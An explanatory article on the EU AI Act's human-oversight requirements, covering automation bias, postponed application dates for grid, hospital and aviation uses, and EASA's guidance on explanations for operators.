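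Human oversight under Article 14 should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya requires providers to enable the people in charge of oversight to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that these people should be able to decide when not to use the system.

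Being aware of automation bias is a weaker standard than being able to resist it. A pilot could describe the bias perfectly and still accept 12 misleading figures out of 20 when busy. A provider who wants good evidence that oversight works should therefore test behaviour, though the article does not prescribe such a test.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) confirms the new dates and notes that they are fixed, so companies shouldn't count on another delay.

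| Where the risk figure is used | How Articles 13 and 14 apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| **Critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, if the system is high-risk** | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| **Hospital, if the system is a high-risk medical device** | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| **Aviation products under EU safety rules** | Through aviation rules that have to take the requirements into account | Depends on those rules |

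The requirements generally apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply even if their design doesn't change.

Hospitals and grid operators already have a lighter duty under Article 4, which since July 2026 has required them to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level of it. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring systems after release, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

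### What EASA's guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing the aviation rules, and its most detailed published guidance on explanations is in a non-binding concept paper from March 2024. EASA asks developers to consider urgency in deciding when an explanation should appear, and to let operators request more detail. Explanations should be short when time is critical and can be fuller when workload is low. Training should cover what to do when the system warns that it is outside its normal conditions or that its output is uncertain, and operators should learn of unsafe conditions in time to act.

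This agrees with most of the evidence on busy operators, but one suggestion is less convincing. EASA observes that operators who trust a system may accept less detail, while those with low trust may want more to build trust. If developers adjusted the display accordingly, operators who already trusted the risk estimate too much would see the least information about its weaknesses.

Two newer documents were still proposals when EASA (2026) summarised its work for a conference in September. The first, published on 10 November 2025, is a set of detailed specifications that EASA intends to use to put the AI Act's high-risk requirements into aviation terms. A later proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular parts of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The second document is a third issue of the concept paper, published on 3 June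 2026 and open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

The September summary also lists questions for regulators to ask a developer. They include what the system should not be used for, how the organisation will detect misuse and declining performance, and whether the operator's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. An airline that has tested its pilots only on quiet flights could not answer the last question.
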